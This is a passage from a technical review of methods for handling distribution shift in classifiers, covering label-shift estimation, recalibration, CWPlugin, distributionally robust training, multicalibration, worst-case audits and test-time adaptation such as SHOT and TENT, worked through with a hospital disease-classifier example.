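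*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of classes under the name Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Saerens and colleagues had already described the idea as the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a forerunner from 1966 in research on medical screening tests. The 2018 paper adds error bounds and shows that the method works with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

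The user first runs the classifier on a reference set and fills in the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of records that the classifier puts in class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. The user then runs the classifier on unlabelled target records and notes the share $\mu_i$ that it puts in each class. Under label shift, the weights $w_j = p_t(j)/p_s(j)$ must satisfy $Cw = \mu$. For the disease classifier this reads

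$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.09 \\ 0.02 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{ill}} \\ w_{\text{healthy}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 \\ 0.69 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows stand for flagged and unflagged patients. The solution is 3 and 0.78, the same weights as before. Multiplying the weight for ill patients by the source prevalence gives $3 \times 10\% = 30\%$.

The system has a single solution only if $C$ is invertible. With two classes, the determinant is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. It is zero if the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, and in that case the share of flagged patients is the same at every prevalence. A classifier that is only slightly better than this gives very imprecise estimates. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, an error of 1 point in the share of flagged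 patients shifts the estimated prevalence by 10 points, compared with 1.4 points in the example. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. With $n$ reference records, $m$ target records and $k$ classes, it holds with high probability that

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{\text{constant}}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

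where $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how close $C$ is to being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, $\sigma_{\min}$ equals the frequency of the rarest class, so rare classes are hard to track however good the model is. In the example, 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 target patients give a standard error of about 3 points on the estimate of 30%.

The method also fails for a class absent from the reference set, and $C$ is not invertible if the classifier never predicts one of the classes. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest filling the matrix with probabilities instead of decisions, or merging classes. Sampling error can also produce negative weights, which they set to zero. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which repeats the estimate as new data arrive, warns that inverting the matrix may amplify slight errors in it.

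### Choosing between the two estimates

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM converges to the true weights if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. EM therefore needs calibration in addition to the invertibility that BBSE needs. In the example with two calibrated scores, both methods give exactly 30%, because the scores contain no more information than the flags. With finer scores EM has an advantage, because it treats a score of 0.95 as stronger evidence of illness than one of 0.55, while BBSE counts both as flags. In the paper's experiments, EM's squared error was 2 to 10 times smaller than BBSE's.

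This ranking depends on calibration. In the CIFAR-10 test described above, EM's error was 0.0002 with well-calibrated probabilities and 0.0080 without calibration, while BBSE's was about 0.0009. *ELSA* (2023) proposes an estimator meant to avoid the calibration step and be as simple to compute as BBSE. Saerens and colleagues also found EM more accurate than the confusion-matrix method, but part of the difference may arise because they computed the matrix from training records, and a classifier makes fewer mistakes on those than on new data.

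An auditor can estimate the error at the new prevalence by applying the weights to the reference set. The classifier missed 20 of 1,000 reference patients and wrongly flagged 90, so the estimated error is $(3 \times 20 + 0.78 \times 90)/1000 = 13\%$, the correct figure for the outbreak. A hospital that sees only flags can use the weights to tell its doctors that 77% of flagged patients and 9% of unflagged ones are now ill. If it receives calibrated probabilities, it can correct each patient's score.

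Lipton and colleagues instead used the weights to retrain the model on reweighted training data, so later papers sometimes describe BBSE as a method that requires retraining. Alexandari and colleagues do this, although they acknowledge in a footnote that the weights can go straight into the output formula, which sometimes lowers accuracy when the probabilities are not calibrated. A customer who cannot retrain can still use the estimate, and loses little by skipping the retraining because deep networks respond weakly to importance weights.

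| Method | From the model | From the source | From the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for a known prevalence | Calibrated probabilities | Class frequencies | The prevalence |
| EM | Calibrated probabilities | Class frequencies; a reference set if the user has to calibrate | Unlabelled inputs |
| BBSE, to estimate class frequencies | Decisions | Reference set | Unlabelled inputs |
| BBSE, then output correction | Calibrated probabilities | Reference set | Unlabelled inputs |
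| BBSE, then retraining | The ability to retrain | Training data and a reference set | Unlabelled inputs |

None of these methods needs target labels, and only the last needs the training data. EM is the only way to estimate prevalence without a reference set, but the customer then has to take the vendor's word that the probabilities are calibrated.

### When something other than class frequency has changed

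Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner, and the new images raise the false-positive rate from 10% to 20% while the prevalence stays at 10%. The classifier now flags $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 26\%$ of patients. BBSE still uses the old false-positive rate of 10%, so it estimates the prevalence as $(0.26 - 0.10)/0.70 = 23\%$. Correcting the outputs with this estimate does harm, because the hospital would believe that 70% of flagged patients are ill. The true share is 31%, down from 47% at the source because of the extra false alarms.

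The flags don't reveal the mistake. With one equation and one unknown, every share of flagged patients between 10% and 80% corresponds to a possible prevalence. Only a share outside that range would expose a problem. For instance, if the classifier flagged 5% of patients, the estimated prevalence would be −7%.

With richer data, a better check is to weight the reference records by the estimated weights and test whether their features then resemble those of the target records, as Lipton and colleagues suggest. This test might well detect the problem with the new scanner, but it misses the concept shift in the smoking town, because the records there look the same as at the source. It can also miss covariate shift, in which case the original score of 0.40 was right and the corrected 0.72 is wrong.

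*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption somewhat. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses, such as mild and severe cases of a disease, and lets the frequency of each subclass change independently. Like EM, the method uses unlabelled target data and needs no retraining. It can handle an outbreak of mostly mild cases, but not a scanner that alters every image, because that still violates its assumption.

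### Recalibrating with target labels

A hospital that has followed up some of its own patients no longer has to assume label shift. It can fit the relation between score and outcome directly. Clinical researchers commonly do this with a logistic regression that has the log-odds of the score as its only input:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original score and $p'$ the new one. The intercept $a$ raises or lowers all scores together, and a slope $b$ below 1 makes extreme scores more moderate. Correcting for a known prevalence is the special case in which $b = 1$ and $a$ is the logarithm of the multiplier, which is $\ln 3.86 = 1.35$ in the example. With two classes, the calibration that Alexandari and colleagues recommend before EM has the same two parameters. They fit these parameters on held-out source records to correct the scores before estimating the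 shift. A hospital that fits them on target outcomes instead needs neither a reference set nor the source prevalence.

If the scores are well calibrated at the source and only the class frequencies have changed, adjusting the intercept is enough. In practice, the slope often needs adjusting too. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) uses labelled data to adapt an image classifier to new class frequencies. In theory, this requires only a constant for each class, but the paper also rescales the probabilities because they were miscalibrated even without a shift.

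Estimating the intercept alone takes fairly few labels. If the scores separate ill from healthy patients about as well as the flags do, labels for 200 randomly chosen patients are enough to estimate it to within about 0.4, with 95% confidence. The score of 0.40 then corrects to between about 0.63 and 0.80. The hospital has to follow up unflagged patients as well as flagged ones, or it learns nothing about low scores.

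Recalibration with a positive slope never changes the order of the patients, so in a two-class problem it affects decisions in the same way as moving the threshold. During the outbreak, a corrected score above 0.5 corresponds to an original score above 0.21, so a hospital that has the original scores can flag everyone above 0.21. The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag anyone whose corrected probability exceeds 10%, which means an original score above about 0.03.

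Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms but does not make the classifier better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Any correction of this kind gives the same result to two patients who had the same original output. In the smoking town, recalibration would correct the average predicted risk, but a smoker and a non-smoker with identical records would still get the same score unless the model had a new input that distinguished them.

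### CWPlugin

With more than two classes there is no single threshold to move, and trying every combination of class weights quickly becomes impractical. *An Efficient Plugin Method for Metric Optimization of Black-Box Models* (Devic, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster search called CWPlugin. It needs a performance measure to maximise, and the model's class probabilities and the true labels for tens or hundreds of target records. It does not use the records themselves, the model's weights or any source data.

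The algorithm picks one class as a fixed point of comparison, say "healthy" in a model that distinguishes healthy patients, flu and pneumonia. It then does the following:

1. Take only the labelled records that are truly flu or healthy.
2. Predict "flu" whenever $\alpha$ times the probability of flu exceeds $1-\alpha$ times the probability of healthy, and try many values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
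3. Keep the $\alpha$ with the best performance and give flu the weight $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Healthy has weight 1.
4. Repeat for pneumonia against healthy.
5. For a new patient, multiply each class probability by its weight and choose the largest product.

Suppose the weights are 1 for healthy, 2 for flu and 4 for pneumonia. Multiplying a patient's probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 by these weights gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.80, so the prediction changes from healthy to pneumonia. With five classes and steps of 0.1, a full search needs 100,000 evaluations, while CWPlugin needs about 40. Devic and colleagues prove that CWPlugin finds the best weights when the measure is a weighted form of accuracy, the data are unlimited and the probabilities are the true ones. For other measures, such as the F-measure, the evidence comes from experiments.

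They trained a simple model to predict the income bracket of 30,000 Californians, then applied it to Texans. They also tested small language models on classifying the sentiment of tweets and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the F-measure, averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Labelled target records | Original model | CWPlugin | Best other correction |
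|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Texas | 50 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 160 | 0.367 | 0.504 | 0.470 |
| Sentence pairs, changed class frequencies | 100 | 0.575 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| Sentence pairs, some labels wrong | 250 | 0.276 | 0.406 | 0.365 |

CWPlugin's gains combine two effects, because it adapts the model to a new population and also tunes it for the F-measure, which the original model was not built to maximise. In the Texas test, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 61.9%, so most of the improvement in the F-measure probably comes from the tuning. A baseline with weights chosen on Californian records would have shown how much, but there was none. The evidence of adaptation is stronger for tweets, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 56.3%. But a calibration method reached 56.2% on the same task, and no correction improved the G-mean, a measure that drops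 sharply if the model performs poorly on any one class.

A customer with more labels can do better by training a separate model. With about 400 or more labelled tweets, a language model trained on those alone outperformed any correction of the original model, but with 160 it did worse than CWPlugin. Devic and colleagues also found that the choice of the fixed class can affect the result, since every weight depends on having enough records of that class. The weighted outputs are not calibrated probabilities, so a doctor should not read them as risks.

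### Corrections for language models

The language models in these tests are small open networks that return a probability for every class, but many commercial chat models return only text. A user who uses such a model to sort messages into categories gets only the chosen category for each message, so EM and CWPlugin have no probabilities to reweight. BBSE still works if the user has a reference set of labelled messages on which the model gets each category right often enough.

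Even with better access, class frequencies may not be the problem. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) studies predictors that estimate, early in a run, whether a language-model agent will complete its task. Agents succeed at different rates, so a predictor built on several agents faces different class frequencies when applied to a new one. The paper corrected the predictions with the new agent's true frequencies, which a user would normally have to estimate. Across all agents combined, the gap between predicted and actual failure fell from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and the gap for success, which was already small, fell from 1.9 to 1.7.

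For individual agents, the correction often did much less. Predicted success for GPT-5 mini was still 14 points off, and predicted failure for two Claude models was off by 11 points each. The differences between agents in the failure predictions hardly shrank. Since the paper used the true frequencies, a better estimate of them would not have removed these errors. A user needs labelled runs from the specific agent to find and correct the errors that remain.

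## Training for the worst case before deployment (from the 2010s)

Reweighting and output correction both need information about the new population. A developer who does not yet know where a model will be used can instead train it to perform acceptably across many possible populations. The standard method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, whereas DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible distributions:

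$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Scarf. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the 2010s.

Suppose the developer can choose between two versions of the disease classifier. Version A misclassifies 8% of young patients and 23% of old ones, and version B misclassifies 14% and 15%. If 20% of the training patients are old, A has the lower average error (11% against 14.2%), so ordinary training selects A. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mix of young and old, the worst-case error is 23% for A and 15% for B, so DRO selects B. But B has the lower average error only at hospitals where more than 43% of patients are old, and hospitals with a smaller share would have fewer errors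 with A.

The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ therefore matters. One option is every distribution within some distance $r$ of the source. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound on the extra loss in the target population. As $r$ grows, one term of the bound shrinks because the set comes closer to the target, and another grows because the model gives up performance to guard against more distributions. They also note that reliable learning is generally impossible if nothing is known about the shift, so the developer must at least guess its size or direction.

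### Group DRO

Sets based on distance can include populations that would never occur. Group DRO avoids this by dividing the training data into groups and letting $\mathcal{Q}$ contain only mixtures of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses $L_g$, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this for clinical data, with one group for each combination of tests that doctors ordered, because ordering habits may change.

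Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the method practical for large networks. Their algorithm gives every group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Take a training record and calculate its loss.
2. Raise the weight of the record's group, by more if the loss is large, then rescale all weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on this record, in proportion to its group's weight.

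They tested group DRO on tasks where a shortcut works for most records but fails in a small group. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against land. An ordinary network was right on 97.3% of test images but only 60.0% in its worst group. In another task, recognising hair colour, group DRO at first did no better than ordinary training (both scored 41.1% in the worst group). The networks had fitted nearly every training record, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had little left to improve. Importance weights lose their effect in deep networks for a similar reason, and a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping helped in both cases. The table gives worst-group accuracy after tuning.

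| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved most of the gain without any worst-case objective.

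Any form of DRO needs the training data and control of training, because the worst case changes whenever the parameters are adjusted and must be found again. Group DRO also needs a group label for each training record, but not for the patients the model later serves, so the groups can be based on information that isn't an input to the finished model. If the developer had recorded smoking for the training patients only, group DRO would offer some protection in the smoking town, even though the change looks like concept shift when judged from the model's inputs alone. A customer who receives a finished model can't apply DRO and can only ask the developer whether it was used.

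### Results on real shifts

The tasks in the table had known shortcuts, and the groups were chosen to match them. Robust training has done much less well on shifts that researchers did not design. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared group DRO with ordinary training on ten datasets with natural shifts, and group DRO did better on only one, a toxic comment detection task. Accuracy for the worst demographic group rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. Two other methods reached about 66%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to oversampling the minority group. The other nine datasets all involve populations absent from training. In one of them, the task was to find tumours on tissue slides from a new hospital, and group DRO reached 68.4% accuracy and ordinary training 70.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A mixture of known hospitals need not resemble a new one.

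Other comparisons also favour simple methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat eight methods designed for unseen populations, and *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning further and outperformed newer methods. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) studied patient subpopulations and found that no approach consistently improved on ordinary training with all the data. Balanced sampling, separate models for each subpopulation, or choosing the model with the best worst-case result typically did better than DRO. Some subpopulations were small, so the study could have missed real differences.

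Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on their tabular tasks, and none consistently beat boosted decision trees. The robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but they did so by lowering accuracy on the source. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to DRO, because they combined it with a plain neural network instead of trees. They also chose each method's settings by accuracy on the source, which may have favoured less robust settings.

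In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, including group DRO, on 12 datasets, four of them medical. The algorithms improved the worst group's results under some types of shift but not others. Yang and colleagues also found that developers can choose between trained models without group labels, because picking the one with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well.

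Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to relax the assumptions of group DRO, one of which is that the groups change only in size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the images within the smallest hair-colour group, and the worst-group accuracy of a leading method fell by about 35%. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for changes within groups. In its test on census data with an altered mix of education levels, worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with DRO based on distance, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method. The gains over ordinary training are large, but the ordinary model was a weak baseline, with an average accuracy of only 55%.

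Group DRO also assumes that the developer knows the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimates them from the data when adapting a pretrained tabular model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method's worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with true groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) adjusts the share of each subgroup in the training data instead of changing the objective. It describes balanced sampling as a simple and effective baseline, which agrees with the older results. Group DRO is worth trying when the developer knows which groups are at risk and has enough records of each. There is little evidence that it beats well-tuned ordinary training for a hospital unlike any in the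 training data.

### Multicalibration

A more modest goal than low error everywhere is to make predictions that are right on average in many populations. Suppose 5% of young patients and 30% of old ones are ill. If 20% of patients at the source are old, the prevalence there is 10%, and a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is calibrated. At a hospital where 60% of patients are old, the prevalence is 20%, but the model's average prediction is still 10%. A model that is right on average within each age group would have an average prediction of 20% there, even though its developer knew nothing about this hospital.

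Multicalibration extends this to a large collection $\mathcal{C}$ of functions $c(x)$, each of which marks a group or weights the records in some way. A predictor $f$ is multicalibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every predicted value $v$,

$$\big|E_{p_s}[c(x)\,(y - f(x)) \mid f(x) = v]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

To achieve this, an algorithm searches for a function and a predicted value where the predictions are systematically too high or too low, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more such pairs.

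Kim, Kern and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a predictor can serve populations that nobody has sampled yet, which they call universal adaptability. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that $\mathcal{C}$ must contain the importance weight $w$ that links the source to the unseen population. Under covariate shift, the average of $y - f(x)$ in that population equals the source average of $w(x)\,(y - f(x))$, which multicalibration keeps between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A hospital can therefore estimate its prevalence to within $\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error, by averaging the predictions for its own unlabelled patients. It does not have to estimate weights or see source data.

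The provider needs labelled source records and must be able to change the predictions, but doesn't necessarily have to retrain the model. The corrections depend only on a patient's record and original score, so the provider can add them to a finished model. A customer with a large enough reference set could do the same.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the collection $\mathcal{C}$. In the example, $w$ is 0.5 for young patients and 3 for old ones. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains just a marker for each age group, the two errors can add up to $3.5\,\varepsilon$, and the multiple would be larger for a population further from the source. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) covers weights outside $\mathcal{C}$ by adding an error term for the distance to the nearest weight that $\mathcal{C}$ can represent. A richer collection reduces that term but takes more labelled data to satisfy. No collection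 of functions of $x$ helps in the smoking town, because the guarantee assumes covariate shift. The guarantee also concerns averages, so a multicalibrated model may still be poor at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

### Auditing a frozen model

The worst-case calculation is useful even when nobody can change the model. An auditor can keep the model fixed, leave out the minimisation and calculate only the maximum. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do this for all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the reference population. The largest possible loss is the average over the worst $\alpha$ of cases. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this gives

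$$\text{worst-case error} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{overall error}}{\alpha}\right)$$

With an overall error of 11% and $\alpha = 20\%$, the worst-case error is $0.11/0.20 = 55\%$. Among 1,000 reference patients, the classifier gets 110 wrong, and the worst possible group of 200 contains all 110 of them and 90 patients it got right.

The same figure applies to any target population in which no combination of record and outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times (here, five times) as common as at the source. The earlier outbreak made ill patients three times as common, so the bound on its error is $3 \times 11\% = 33\%$, while the actual error was 13%.

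The bound is this pessimistic because it allows a group assembled from the mistakes themselves, which one can identify only after learning the outcomes. Real populations differ in things like age, region or equipment, and a classifier's mistakes rarely all fall on one side of such a division. The auditor can therefore consider only subpopulations defined by chosen attributes $Z$, replacing each patient's loss with the average loss for patients who share those attributes. In the reference set with 800 young and 200 old patients, the classifier errs on 8% and 23% of them, which gives the following worst-case errors:

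| Smallest share considered | Any subpopulation | Subpopulations defined by age |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 14% |
| 20% | 55% | 23% |
| 10% | 100% | 23% |

The tighter figures assume the error rate within each age group stays the same. If another hospital's old patients are frailer, the error there could exceed 23%.

An auditor can also start from the highest acceptable error and find how small a subpopulation can be before the model might exceed it. If the limit is 20%, the model meets it on every subpopulation defined by age that makes up at least a quarter of patients. If subpopulations can be defined in any way, they would have to make up at least 55% of patients for the model to meet the limit on all of them.

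With many attributes, few patients share exactly the same values, so Li, Namkoong and Xia fit a second model that predicts the loss from $Z$. They fit it on one part of the reference set and use another part to select the patients with the highest predicted losses. They then correct the estimate by the difference between actual and predicted losses in that group. If the second model fails to predict high losses for a group that has them, the worst-case estimate will be too low.

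The audit needs a reference set with the chosen attributes and the model's decisions on it, but no training data, weights or records from the target.

Li, Namkoong and Xia applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. In the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. They also compared four classifiers of satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. One had the lowest average loss, but another, built on the pretrained model CLIP, had a much lower worst-case loss. The audit used only these older images, but the CLIP model it favoured was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy on the later images was 56% overall, against 51–53% for the others, and 38% on images from Africa, against 31–33%. Four models on one dataset are little evidence that this works in general,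 and the CLIP model's accuracy on the later African images was still 23 points below its overall accuracy on the older images.

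## Adapting without the training data, with and then without the weights (from 2020)

Robust training takes place before anyone knows which population the model will serve. A hospital that already runs the model has unlabelled records of its own patients, which the developer lacked. Since 2020, researchers have proposed many ways to adapt a trained model using such records, without the training data. The first methods changed the model's weights. Later ones use only some of its internal signals, and the most recent need only an API that returns probabilities.

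Most of this work concerns image classifiers under covariate shift, such as when photographs are taken in fog. None of it helps with concept shift, as in the smoking town.

### SHOT

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) adapts a trained classifier using unlabelled target images and no source data. In its method, SHOT (source hypothesis transfer), the network's earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer turns those features into class scores. SHOT keeps the last layer fixed and retrains the earlier ones so that target images produce features the last layer can classify.

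Without labels, the training signal has to come from the predictions themselves. Let $p_i$ be the model's class probabilities for target case $i$ and $\bar p$ their average over all $n$ cases. The entropy of a prediction,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

is zero when the model is certain of one class and largest when it gives all classes the same probability. SHOT maximises

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

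The first term rewards spreading the predictions over all classes, and the second rewards confidence in each prediction. SHOT also gives each image a provisional label, or pseudo-label, for the class whose average features it most resembles, and trains on these labels.

The first term favours equal class frequencies. If 10% of patients are ill and the classifier is certain and right about everyone, $I$ is 0.33. If it is just as certain but labels half of them ill, $I$ is 0.69. A hospital testing for a rare disease should therefore be wary of this objective, or replace the first term with one that fits the class frequencies it expects.

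SHOT needs the weights, permission to change them and a collection of target inputs, but no reference set or target labels.

### TENT

SHOT trains on the whole target collection before use. *Tent* (2020) adapts the model during use, one batch of cases at a time, a form of test-time adaptation. It minimises the average entropy of the predictions, which is only the confidence part of SHOT's objective. The model must output probabilities, and the user must be able to compute gradients through it.

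TENT changes less than 1% of the parameters, all of them in the normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a signal $g$ inside the network, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In batch normalisation, the most common type in older image networks, the model stores $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training. TENT replaces them with the values from the current target batch, then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent on the entropy. If a new scanner makes every image darker, using the batch's own mean removes much of the difference. The same step can do harm when the mix of classes changes. In a batch of mostly ill patients, the mean differs because of the illness, so subtracting it removes evidence the classifier needs.

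Most of TENT's benefit comes from replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the results that *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected from earlier publications. The table gives error rates for models tested on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, one kind after another.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | New batch statistics only | TENT |
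|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | 43.5% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | 46.5% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) | 82.0% | 65.2% | 62.5% |

The figures come from several studies, so small differences between them mean little. They still suggest that someone with the weights should try the new statistics first, since that step requires no training and is easy to undo.

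### Why low entropy can mean confident wrong answers

With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of illness and $p$ the corresponding probability. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises $z$ when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. For a single case on its own, this only strengthens the current prediction, whether right or wrong. Adaptation can correct mistakes because cases share parameters, so a change that strengthens the predictions for many clear cases may also turn a doubtful case's prediction from wrong to right.

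Minimising entropy may also move correct cases to the wrong side. Suppose a hospital has 90 healthy patients with log-odds of −2 and 10 ill patients with log-odds of +2, so the classifier gets everyone right. The average entropy is 0.37. If the only adjustable parameter is a constant added to every patient's log-odds, minimising entropy makes that constant more and more negative. When the constant reaches −4, the average entropy is 0.05 and the classifier classifies everyone as healthy. TENT has many more parameters and won't necessarily do this, but its objective doesn't rule it out. SHOT's first term would discourage this change, because $I$ falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

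The damage can build up, since each update starts from the model the previous one produced. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the corruptions, which is higher than the error without adaptation.

Later methods try to prevent this. EATA, as described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), updates the model only on cases with low entropy. SAR also filters out uncertain cases, and looks for parameters $\theta$ at which the entropy stays low even after a small change $\Delta$:

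$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le r} H(\theta+\Delta)$$

This is meant to make it harder for a few misleading cases to push the model into collapse. CoTTA resets a small random share of the weights to their original values at each step. For inputs that may belong to no known class, some methods raise the entropy, whereas TENT lowers it.

Filtering by confidence lets confident mistakes through. Maharana and colleagues point out that confidence is least reliable under severe shift, when adaptation matters most. A hospital that adapts its own copy should keep the original weights and compare the two versions on labelled cases, because falling entropy is not evidence that accuracy is rising.

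### Reading features without changing the weights

Some software gives access to a model's features but not its gradients. T3A can adapt a model in this setting because it takes no gradient steps. It replaces the last layer with one average per class, computed from the features of the target cases that the model assigns to that class. It then assigns each new case to the class with the closest average. However, wrong initial predictions distort the averages.

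FOA leaves the network unchanged and learns an additional input, called a prompt. It tries many candidate prompts and keeps improving on those that score well. The score combines the entropy of the predictions with the difference between the network's internal signals on target data and statistics computed from source data. The difference term guards against prompts that merely make the model confident. FOA therefore needs grey-box access and some source information, even though it uses no gradients.

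### Changing the outputs of a black box

An API customer can change the model's inputs and outputs, or train another model on its outputs. In the tests below, the API returns a probability for every class. If it returned only "flag" or "no flag", the customer could not compute each prediction's entropy.

LAME (2022) changes the outputs. It assumes that similar cases should have similar labels, so it pulls each prediction towards those of its neighbours in the same batch. If $q_i$ is the model's original prediction for case $i$, $z_i$ the corrected one and $w_{ij}$ the similarity between cases $i$ and $j$, LAME repeats the update

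$$z_{i,c} \propto q_{i,c}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{j,c}\Big)$$

for every class $c$ until the values settle. Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 45% chance of illness, and two similar patients, each with a similarity weight of 0.5, have a 90% chance. The first update raises the patient's figure to 65%. If the two neighbours are in fact healthy, the update spreads their error.

LAME needs no gradients and no additional queries. But the original method measures similarity using the model's features, which an API does not return, so a customer would have to compute similarity another way, for example with a public image model.

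### Changing the inputs

Changing the inputs works best when the customer knows what is wrong with them. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020) considered images that differ from the source in brightness, contrast or rotation. They trained a small network to choose the correction for each image that would make the classifier most confident. On darkened and low-contrast photographs, this unsupervised method did better than retraining the whole classifier on fewer than 1,000 labelled target images. It recovered less accuracy on overexposed images, because changing the brightness cannot restore lost colours.

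This method leaves the classifier unchanged but still needs its gradients, to determine how a change in the correction would affect the confidence. A black-box method has to estimate that effect from queries, which is called zeroth-order optimisation. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss at the current setting $\theta$. The user picks $q$ random directions $u_j$, takes a small step $\mu$ in each, and queries the model again:

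$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{\mu q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big(f(\theta+\mu u_j)-f(\theta)\big)\,u_j$$

The estimate gives a large weight to directions in which the loss changes a lot. A few queries can give a useful estimate when there are only three settings to adjust, but Zhang and colleagues adjust 39,936 pixel values in experiments described below. With that many values, 16 random directions give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically only about $\sqrt{16/39936} = 0.02$, where 1 would mean the same direction.

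*SODA* (2023) applies zeroth-order search to a network that modifies each image before the classifier receives it. In early attempts, this network damaged the images more than it adapted them. The paper traces the problem to the pseudo-labels, because the search treats the classifier's own answers as the truth and many of them are wrong. SODA therefore splits the target images in two:

1. It treats the most confident predictions as labels, with a cap on the number per class, and trains the network to make the classifier reproduce them.
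2. For the other images it ignores the predicted labels and maximises $I$, the quantity that SHOT uses.

The paper reports improvements on standard image benchmarks without source data or access to the weights, but training takes many queries. It makes repeated passes over the images, and each pass queries every image once for the current setting and once more for each random direction. Like $I$, SODA is biased toward equal class frequencies, and its cap on labels per class has a similar effect.

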